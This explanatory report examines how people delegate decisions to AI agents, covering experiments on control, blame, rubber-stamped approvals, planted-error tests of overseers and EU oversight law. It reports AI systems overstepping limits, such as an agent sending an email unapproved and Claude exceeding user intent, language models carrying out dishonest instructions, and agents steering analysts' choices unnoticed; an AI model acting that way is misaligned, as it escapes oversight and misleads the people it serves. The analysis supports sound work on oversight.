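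Letting people change some predictions by any amount worked less reliably. In the airline task, letting people overrule 10 of the model's 20 predictions raised its use from 47% to 77%, but they were no more accurate than people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all. In a further experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it. The furniture maker could try something similar by letting its buyer change the agent's order quantities by up to 5%. This method is harder to apply to the choice of supplier, because the buyer can't make a small adjustment to a choice between supplier B and supplier C.

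### What people will pay for control

These experiments suggest that people value control, but they don't measure its monetary value. Two papers from 2014 do, although in both the alternative to deciding was relying on another person.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked them how likely each was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 56.4% figure is already based on each person's own beliefs. Suppose a participant can win $20 and thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly, against 65% for her partner. She would win $12 on average by betting on herself and $13 by betting on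 her partner, so she gives up about 8% of her expected winnings if she picks herself. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15%.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz had a participant acting as principal either choose a project herself or leave the choice to another participant, whose interests differed from hers. The project was more likely to succeed if whoever chose it put in more effort. The principal stated the minimum effort the other participant would have to make for her to hand over the choice. At that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the choice and giving it away.

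A principal could keep a decision or delegate it, and each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes. The experimenters later offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each. If the decision right had no value in itself, the two sums should have been equal. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery about 17% more. They had in effect required that premium to give up the decision.

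A premium of this size would often determine whether someone in a firm delegates a decision. In the earlier example of a buyer and an AI with a success rate of 0.9, giving the AI the decision right raised the firm's payoff by only about 1%. A buyer who required a 10% improvement before delegating would keep the decision, and the firm would lose that gain. People may value control differently when they delegate to software, since no other person gains power over them.

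### Who gets the blame

*Shifting the Blame*, a 2012 experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, isolated the effect of blame. One participant could divide money equally among four people, divide it unequally in favour of himself and a second participant, or let the second participant choose between the two divisions. One of the people who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others. If the first participant delegated and the second chose the unequal division, most of the punishment fell on the second. The sums were the same whoever chose, so the difference in punishment came from responsibility for the choice. Participants also delegated more often when punishment was possible.

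In that experiment, fear of blame made people more willing to delegate. It could have the opposite effect with an AI agent, which nobody can fire or fine. The buyer who switched the agent on may be the only person her boss can blame. Dietvorst and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A buyer who expects this has good reason to approve every order herself, even if she trusts the agent and doesn't enjoy the work.

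The firm could reduce her fear by stating in advance that she won't be held responsible for an order the agent places within its mandate. It is less clear how much that would change her behaviour, because experiments on forecasting and quiz questions don't involve a boss.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using the same AI in a bargaining game. They recruited 324 people and analysed the 81 groups of three (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each player had chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. Players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to trade. A game lasted nine turns,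 and players earned a bonus based on how much they increased the value of their chips.

Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

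The researchers measured each group's total gain from trading as a share of the largest gain possible. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI had achieved a share of 0.537.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Offers for which players used the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
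| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. Of the three kinds of help tested, only access to the delegate appeared to raise group surplus, from about 54% of the maximum to about 62%. The evidence for this increase is suggestive, with a p-value of 0.033 before correction for testing three kinds of help and 0.10 after. The standard error was 0.040, so the data fit anything from almost no benefit to an increase of about 0.16 (16 percentage points). The effect on individual players was 0.028, with a p-value of 0.067 before correction.

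Players who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. One wrote that it helped when the strategy became less obvious, and added, "I also like that I still have full control." Players who wanted no AI had reported the lowest confidence in their own play before the game, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 4.0 or more for the others.

### The human filter and its limits

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter". Offers made with the AI's help produced larger joint gains on average, but players with an adviser or a coach could dilute or ignore its suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 31% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first answer 96% of the time. People also tend to propose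 equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which feel fair but miss some of the possible gains.

The numbers in the table only partly fit this explanation. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help were worth nearly as much as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29), and players used the adviser for more of their offers. Most of the gap between the two kinds of game comes from offers people made without AI, which were worth 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. A filter on the AI's suggestions can't directly explain that difference.

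One possible reason is that the delegate's bolder proposals improved the whole pool of offers, as Zhu and colleagues argue. In the delegate games, players who never used AI for a proposal gained 0.218 on average. That was 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups without AI, and more than the 0.201 gained by players who used the delegate. If the effect is real, a person who refuses to delegate slightly reduces everyone else's gains. But the difference had a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction, and good bargainers may have been more likely to make their own proposals. The adviser's offers were about as good and nearly as numerous, yet players who didn't use the adviser gained nothing from them.

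Time pressure is another possible reason. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. With the adviser or the coach, players had to read the response and act on it in the time left, whereas the delegate made the move itself. An office buyer with an hour to review a proposal might add more value than a player with under a minute.

The comparison with groups that had no AI also relies on players recruited for an earlier experiment. Players in the new experiment weren't told that the AI bargained better than people, so their preference for the adviser may partly reflect reasonable caution. Chip trading is a single stylised game, and nobody had to deal with the same partner after it ended. In a real supplier relationship, an equal swap that gives up some money today can be a good investment.

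The experiment did not offer participants the option between adviser and delegate, in which the AI acts unless a person objects in time. Zhu and colleagues suggest this veto window to keep the delegate's gains while giving people back some control. They warn that the benefit shrinks if users feel they have to check every action.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Bargaining for chips shows little about which everyday tasks people would hand over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents between April and July 2026. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

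In 15% of answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, in 16% they wanted it to do none, and the rest fell in between. Communication tasks such as translation and scheduling appointments had the highest share of "entire" answers, at 25%, followed by travel at 21%. Mental health had the highest share of "none" answers, at 32%. For personal finance, 17% chose "entire" and 19% chose "none".

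Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. On a five-point scale, each extra point of trust went with about half a point more automation, after adjustment for the other factors. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference after the same adjustment, even though people were particularly worried about it in personal finance. These are associations, and trusting the agent and wanting automation may partly reflect the same attitude.

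In written answers, many people wanted to give the agent some independence but keep some control. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People explicitly requested review, approval or a final say in only 8.8% of the answers, while in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Those who didn't request approval may still have wanted it, because the question was an open-ended one about how the AI should do the task, and people may not mention a safeguard that they take for granted.

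The survey participants answered questions about an imagined agent, and most knew AI well and viewed it favourably. People who have just seen an agent spend their money may answer differently.

### An email nobody had approved

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed what happened when an agent did act. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The files were invented and the email account was for testing. After each task, the students rated several aspects of the task from 1 to 5.

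| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent had to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the task was the agent sending the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for review.

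The researchers had labelled the assignment check the highest-stakes task, yet students were comfortable with the agent doing it. The agent only identified the right file, so students could check its answer before acting on it. The email, however, went to another person, and nobody could take it back. By that logic, a firm should expect more resistance to an agent that places orders than to one that ranks suppliers, even if the ranking largely determines which supplier gets the order.

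Students also rated the agent least successful on the email task, so some of their regret may have been disappointment with the result. The email task differed from the others in several ways, and the sample was small, with 20 students from one department. A cleaner test would have the agent write the same email for everyone and vary only whether it asks before sending.

Some students were also surprised by actions with much smaller consequences. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 mentioned that the agent had saved a file without telling them. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen provides both for payments.

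### What experienced users do

The students were new to agents, but data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offer some evidence about more experienced users. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval, which is automated execution in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%.

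Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. The two trends are compatible, because somebody who approves each step can refuse a bad action and rarely needs to interrupt. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That may be true, but the figures don't show how many of the other 91% of turns should have been interrupted.

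Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An agent that asks at the right moments could make people more comfortable letting it work alone, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be doing so.

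People who dislike working with the agent probably stop long before their 750th session. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore come from these people leaving, rather than from individual users trusting the agent more. Some users may also have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

Most of this evidence comes from programming. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, and software engineering also accounted for almost half of the tool actions by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most. A programmer can run tests on the agent's work and usually restore an earlier version if something breaks, but a buyer can't test a supplier in the same way, and the supplier may not accept returns. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample appeared to be irreversible,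 so the data include few actions of the kind that bothered the students most.

### When a vague goal makes cheating easier

People may also hand over a decision for the worse reason that an agent can do something they would not want to do themselves. Psychologists call the separation between a person and the harm they cause "moral distance". Köbis and colleagues studied it in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

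The participants' main task was to report the result of a die roll. Higher numbers paid more, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine, which they could instruct in one of three ways. They could write explicit rules, such as what to report after a roll of two. They could choose example data for the machine to learn from, with some datasets containing more honest reports than others. Or they could set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit and leave the machine to work out what to report.

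About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That share fell to about 75% when they gave an agent explicit rules, about half when they gave it example data, and between 12% and 16% when they only had to set it a goal. Participants who chose "maximise profit" did not have to write down a false number, but the result was the same as if they had.

The effect appeared whether or not participants had a choice about delegating, so dishonest people choosing to use machines doesn't fully explain it. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people. They didn't always ask the models to cheat more often than they asked people, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate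 it.

A manager who would never tell an employee to mislead customers might tell a sales agent to "maximise revenue" and not ask how. In these experiments, explicit rules were the safest instruction, but they took the most work to write, which removes much of the convenience of using an agent. A firm could instead keep the broad goal and add specific prohibitions, such as no false claims about stock levels, but it would then have to check whether the agent obeys them.

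### Whether acceptance follows quality

A sensible principal would give an agent more freedom as it improved, and there is some sign that Anthropic's own staff do this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Across all users, Claude Code's longest stretches of unattended work also grew, but smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that growing capability was not the only cause of this increase, and that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

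The experiments give more reason to doubt that people more readily accept better systems. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey more than doubled a model's take-up by letting people adjust it, without improving the model itself. In the chip game, people preferred the adviser to the delegate, although the same model powered both. People who trusted AI more before the first game used it more during play, so part of the difference in use existed before they had seen it make an offer.

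People can also accept agents too readily. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Seeing a forecasting model's errors made people trust it too little, but buyers don't see the bargains a purchasing agent misses, so these failures may not reduce trust at all. A buyer could easily reject a good agent over one obvious mistake and keep a mediocre one whose failures she doesn't notice.

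The furniture maker should therefore not judge the agent's quality by how comfortable its buyer is with it. It could have the buyer and the agent choose suppliers for the same 200 orders, then compare the prices, delivery times and defects. If the agent did better, showing the buyer the results might not persuade her to use it, since most people who saw a model outperform a human forecaster still avoided the model. The firm would probably have more success if it also let her make small changes to the agent's orders and cancel any of them before they went out.

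## When a human approves but the machine decides

A buyer who can cancel any of the agent's orders before they go out has formal authority over every purchase, but she has real authority only if the outcome depends on her judgement. An AI agent can acquire the real authority even if the firm requires her approval for every order. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent controls which options and what information reach the buyer.
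2. Checking them costs her effort.
3. She expects that she would agree with the agent if she did check.

She therefore approves the order unread, and the firm gets the same purchases that automated execution would have given it. This is rubber-stamping.

Even a careful buyer may approve orders without checking them. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, or €10 of her time, and one order in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost the firm €1,000. If she would find four out of five mistakes, a check saves €8 on average, less than the €10 it costs, so she is right to skip it. The purchases may also be good. But the firm would be wrong to treat her signature as a safeguard and give the agent a larger budget because of it.

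Owners also approve most of what their human buyers propose, but occasional checks keep those buyers careful. Checking an AI agent's proposals does not make it more careful unless someone uses the results to change its instructions or model.

### Breaking the premises

The first premise fails if the buyer has a source of information that the agent doesn't control, such as the full list of quotations or a phone call to a supplier. *Behavioural feasible set* argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Asking the same agent to think again may not help much. The paper tested an open model on 20 business decisions, each with two options, before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change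 its recommendation when the circumstances changed.

The design of the approval form matters too. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment in which people chose between baskets of prizes and took a pre-selected basket about 88% of the time. The furniture maker could at least stop pre-selecting supplier B. Replacing the buyer with a second AI could make the problem worse, because several language models accepted the pre-selected basket more often than people.

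A firm can also weaken the agent's control over information by having it present evidence without recommending anything, but this can make checking slower. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI that made recommendations with one that helped people assess their own hypotheses. The recommendations led people to say yes on less evidence, while the hypothesis-based version caused no significant shift. Overall accuracy was about the same, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypothesis-based version and 28.9 with the recommendations.

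The expense of checking, the second premise, is already a problem at firms that use many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that reviewers faced with this much output must either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more AI agents. But some checks can be much cheaper. If the approval screen showed the other quotations next to supplier B's price, the buyer might need only two minutes, or €1 of her time. Even if she found only half of the mistakes, the check would save €5 on average and be worth doing.

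The third premise weakens when the buyer has a reason to expect disagreement. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes agents that researchers built with the people the agents would represent. When these people and their agents answered questions about new energy proposals, their agreement ranged from almost none to complete. The paper warns that helping to design such an agent may lead people to trust it too much. A buyer who helped write the agent's instructions could easily make this mistake, so the firm might show her past orders on which she and the agent chose differently.

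It could also have a second agent argue for another supplier. People may welcome this more than one would expect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser to ask about a dilemma. About 40% chose one that shared their reasons but favoured a different decision, 31% chose one that agreed on both, and 29% chose one that shared only their decision. People who choose to hear an objection may not act on it, but the buyer would at least have one to consider.

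### Three suppliers on a shortlist

Many managers do more than click to approve. Suppose the agent collects 40 quotations and gives a manager the three cheapest. She reads all three carefully, considers how often each supplier delivers late, and picks B. She never saw D, the fourth cheapest, which is also in the table.

| Supplier | Price | Expected cost of late deliveries | Total | On the shortlist? |
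|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €7,600 | €900 | €8,500 | Yes |
| B | €7,800 | €500 | €8,300 | Yes |
| C | €7,900 | €1,200 | €9,100 | Yes |
| D | €8,000 | €50 | €8,050 | No |

The manager's judgement saved the firm €200 compared with A, the cheapest quotation, but leaving D off the shortlist cost it €250. She had real authority over the choice between A, B and C, but not over whether the firm would consider anyone else. If she had told the agent to shortlist by price alone, D's exclusion would follow from her own rule, but if the agent chose that criterion, the agent made the decision to exclude D.

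In the earlier example of a biased stock manager, the firm kept some control by ruling out orders above 9,000 boxes. A shortlist gives an agent the same kind of power over a manager. If the agent listed B with two suppliers that were more expensive and less punctual, it could be sure she would pick B. She would really compare the three suppliers, but her comparison wouldn't affect the outcome.

The manager decides to the extent that the choice of supplier depends on her priorities and knowledge. The firm can test this by changing one thing at a time. It could shuffle the shortlist, and she should still pick the same supplier. It could give the same list to a second manager who cares more about price. If the two managers never choose differently, the list has probably determined the choice. The firm could also add a supplier the agent omitted to some lists at random. If the added supplier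 often wins, the agent's selection has been controlling much of the result. A record of the manager sending lists back and buying from suppliers the agent left out would also be good evidence that she decides.

The approver's own account of her decision would be much weaker evidence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to value houses whose listing prices had been altered. The listing price influenced experienced estate agents as strongly as it influenced students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

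### Analysts whose agents followed a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported an experiment that tests for real authority by changing what the agent favours. They recruited 50 people with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse whether an advisory programme had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the programme.

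The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Each decision had two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent had instructions to make the best honest case for it, without distorting the data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

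Analysts went with the agent's side in 86% of these decisions. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip matches an analyst's own choice half the time. If analysts simply followed the agent in some cases and chose independently in the rest, they would have followed it in 72% of cases and matched it by chance in half of the other 28%. The agents had the most influence over the choice of productivity measure (92%) and the least over which farms the analysis covered (81%).

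Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They switched in 60% of cases after one opposing argument from the agent, and in 6% of cases when it agreed with them.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts recommended expansion 54% of the time when the agent favoured it and 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). By then, analysts could compare a numerical estimate with the cooperative's productivity target, but the agents had already influenced the methods behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned sides on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue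 the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The manager with the shortlist is in a similar position, because she chooses last, after the agent has shaped most of what her choice depends on.

When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

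An analyst who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is using her judgement, and neither option was wrong. But she would probably have accepted the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way, so in that sense the coin determined her choice, whether she felt persuaded or just went along.

The 86% figure comes from an experiment in which Herdagdelen and colleagues compared agents with deliberately strong, opposing leanings, so it doesn't show how often analysts follow an ordinary agent. The experiment also covered only one task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that six of them made serious errors of method, compared with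 three of the 50 who had an agent. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent, but these results don't suggest that a firm's analysts would do better alone.

Because both options were reasonable, the experiment can't show whether people would follow bad advice. In a separate project, which TecnoAndroid also describes, Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro gave people deliberately wrong AI suggestions for hard questions. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, people became much less willing to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

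### What an approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's default approval prompts with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex.

The rate alone can't show that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are bad. Three very different reviewers would all have an approval rate of 97%:

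| Reviewer | Proposals rejected | Bad proposals caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | The 30 bad ones | 30 |
| Clicks at random | Any 30 | About 1 |
| Distrusts unfamiliar wording | 30 sound ones | 0 |

If only five of 1,000 proposals were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, and a rate of 97% would mean the reviewer was refusing good ones. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. Since then, Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have read fewer of the prompts.

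The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they don't approve whatever appears on the screen. But a plan is easier to read than a technical command, and people may reject a plan because they have thought of something better. A firm can't infer from the two rates how many dangerous commands its staff would let through.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They caught the command 143 times (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Those who got that far may have been quicker to click from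 the start, but the decline is also consistent with people coming to assume that they will agree.

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A firm that kept both could mistakenly believe it had two independent safeguards, even though the testers would add very little to the automated check.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to promote its new default, which it says lets customers get more work done. The testers worked in a test environment, where an error couldn't damage their own code. A programmer protecting her company's customer database might well catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, which we would need to know to fully judge their attention.

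Real sessions provide some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and another AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic was more cautious about replacing people in its earlier article. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its comparison is therefore good evidence against approval prompts as people usually handle them, but not against careful review of a few important decisions.

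### Who decides under European law

European courts have also had to distinguish between a person signing off on a decision and a person making it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

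Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign everything. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say the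 bank had made the decision and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

In the terms used here, the Court looked for real authority. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That is close to an approval rate, and a bank that examined every application independently could have produced the same pattern. Inferring that the bank deferred to the score is more reasonable for credit scores, because a loan officer usually can't see how the agency arrived at a score and so has little basis to disagree. But the Court didn't specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply, so firms whose staff sometimes depart from an AI's recommendation can't be sure whether it covers them.

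Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), override the system's output and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each decision. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

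The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

An order for boxes from a limited company falls outside both provisions. If the furniture maker used an AI agent to decide which customers could pay for a sofa in instalments, both could apply. Employees who approved the agent's refusals would then need to be able to change them. The duty on automation bias may be the hardest to meet, because most of the analysts in the coin-flip experiment didn't mention the agent's influence even when they had to explain their choices.

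### Green's objection and tests with planted errors

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that a nominal human check makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can also blame the overseer when something goes wrong. On this view, adding an approval button to a bad system can do more harm than adding nothing, because without the button someone might have refused to buy the system.

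Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public should then be able to review and approve these justifications before the agency adopts the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms run unattended.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so it can fairly be read as prohibiting systems that nobody can oversee. But most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance. Unless they have to test people on realistic work, they could meet the requirement on paper with a stop button and a training course.

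Human review can also happen after a decision, when an applicant contests a refusal. She may bring information the AI never had, and her complaint gives the reviewer a reason to expect a mistake. This weakens the first and third premises. Someone who would rubber-stamp a thousand refusals may still review the ten contested ones well, although this doesn't help applicants who never complain.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are often unreliable and asks how institutions can guard against this. His suggestions include collective decisions and limited terms of office. A firm can also measure its overseers' reliability by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags.

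The furniture maker could slip 20 bad orders into the buyer's queue over a few months, some with the wrong box size and others from a supplier with a record of late deliveries. The system would have to block these orders even if she approved them. If she caught all 20, the firm could be 95% confident that she misses less than 14% of such errors. If she caught three, she would be catching about the same share as Anthropic's testers did.

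The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, and they must be rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A buyer who knows that every fifth order is a test will be more alert than in ordinary work, so her score will overstate how well she catches real errors.

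Planted errors also can't test decisions that have no wrong answer, such as whether a lower price is worth a slower delivery. For those, the firm can borrow the method of Herdagdelen and colleagues and randomly vary which of two acceptable suppliers the agent recommends. If the buyer follows the recommendation almost every time, the agent is making that decision.

Such tests partly address Green's objection, because they give a firm evidence when its oversight doesn't work. If the buyer catches only three of the 20 bad orders, the firm can send her fewer orders, with better information, and test her again. If she still misses most of the bad ones, the firm should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and set the agent's spending limit as if nobody were checking.

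## When human override improves decisions and when it makes them worse

A buyer who catches most of the agent's bad orders can still cost the firm money, because she will probably also replace some good orders with worse ones. Planted errors measure only how many mistakes she finds. To learn whether her right to override is worth keeping, the firm also has to subtract the good decisions she spoils and the cost of her time:

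V = N × [p × c × G − (1 − p) × s × L − r]

Here N is the number of decisions and p is the share the agent gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong decisions, each for a gain of G, and wrongly changes a share s of the correct ones, each for a loss of L. Each review costs r.

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders and 5% of them are wrong. Correcting a wrong order gains the firm $1,000, changing a correct order to a wrong one loses it $400, and each review costs $5.

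| | Reviewer catches 60% of errors | Reviewer catches 14% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from corrected orders | 30 × $1,000 = $30,000 | 7 × $1,000 = $7,000 |
| Loss from spoiled orders (5% of 950) | 47.5 × $400 = $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net value of the override right | +$6,000 | −$17,000 |

The lower catch rate is about what Anthropic's testers achieved with dangerous commands. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything unread also spoils very few good orders. If the reviewer who catches 14% of bad orders spoiled only 1% of good ones, the firm would lose $1,800 instead of $17,000. A reviewer who intervenes often and badly does much more harm than one who isn't paying attention.

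Most of the better reviewer's overrides are mistakes too, since only 30 of her 77.5 changes improve an order. The firm still gains, because a correction saves two and a half times what a spoiled order costs. But if her skill stays the same and the agent improves until only 2% of its orders are wrong, she corrects 12 orders and spoils 49, and the firm loses $12,600. On these figures, letting her override the agent loses the firm money once the agent's error rate falls below about 4%.

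### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

Firms rarely know how often their staff override good decisions, because they see only the result of the decision that took effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, solved this problem at a car parts retailer. A software tool recommended which products to remove from which stores, and the retailer's merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

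The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products. A growing product has a short sales history that is of little use for predicting its future sales, and a merchant may know, for example, that many cars of a certain model are about to reach the age at which a part wears out. Merchants have less to add on a mature product because the tool can learn from years of sales.

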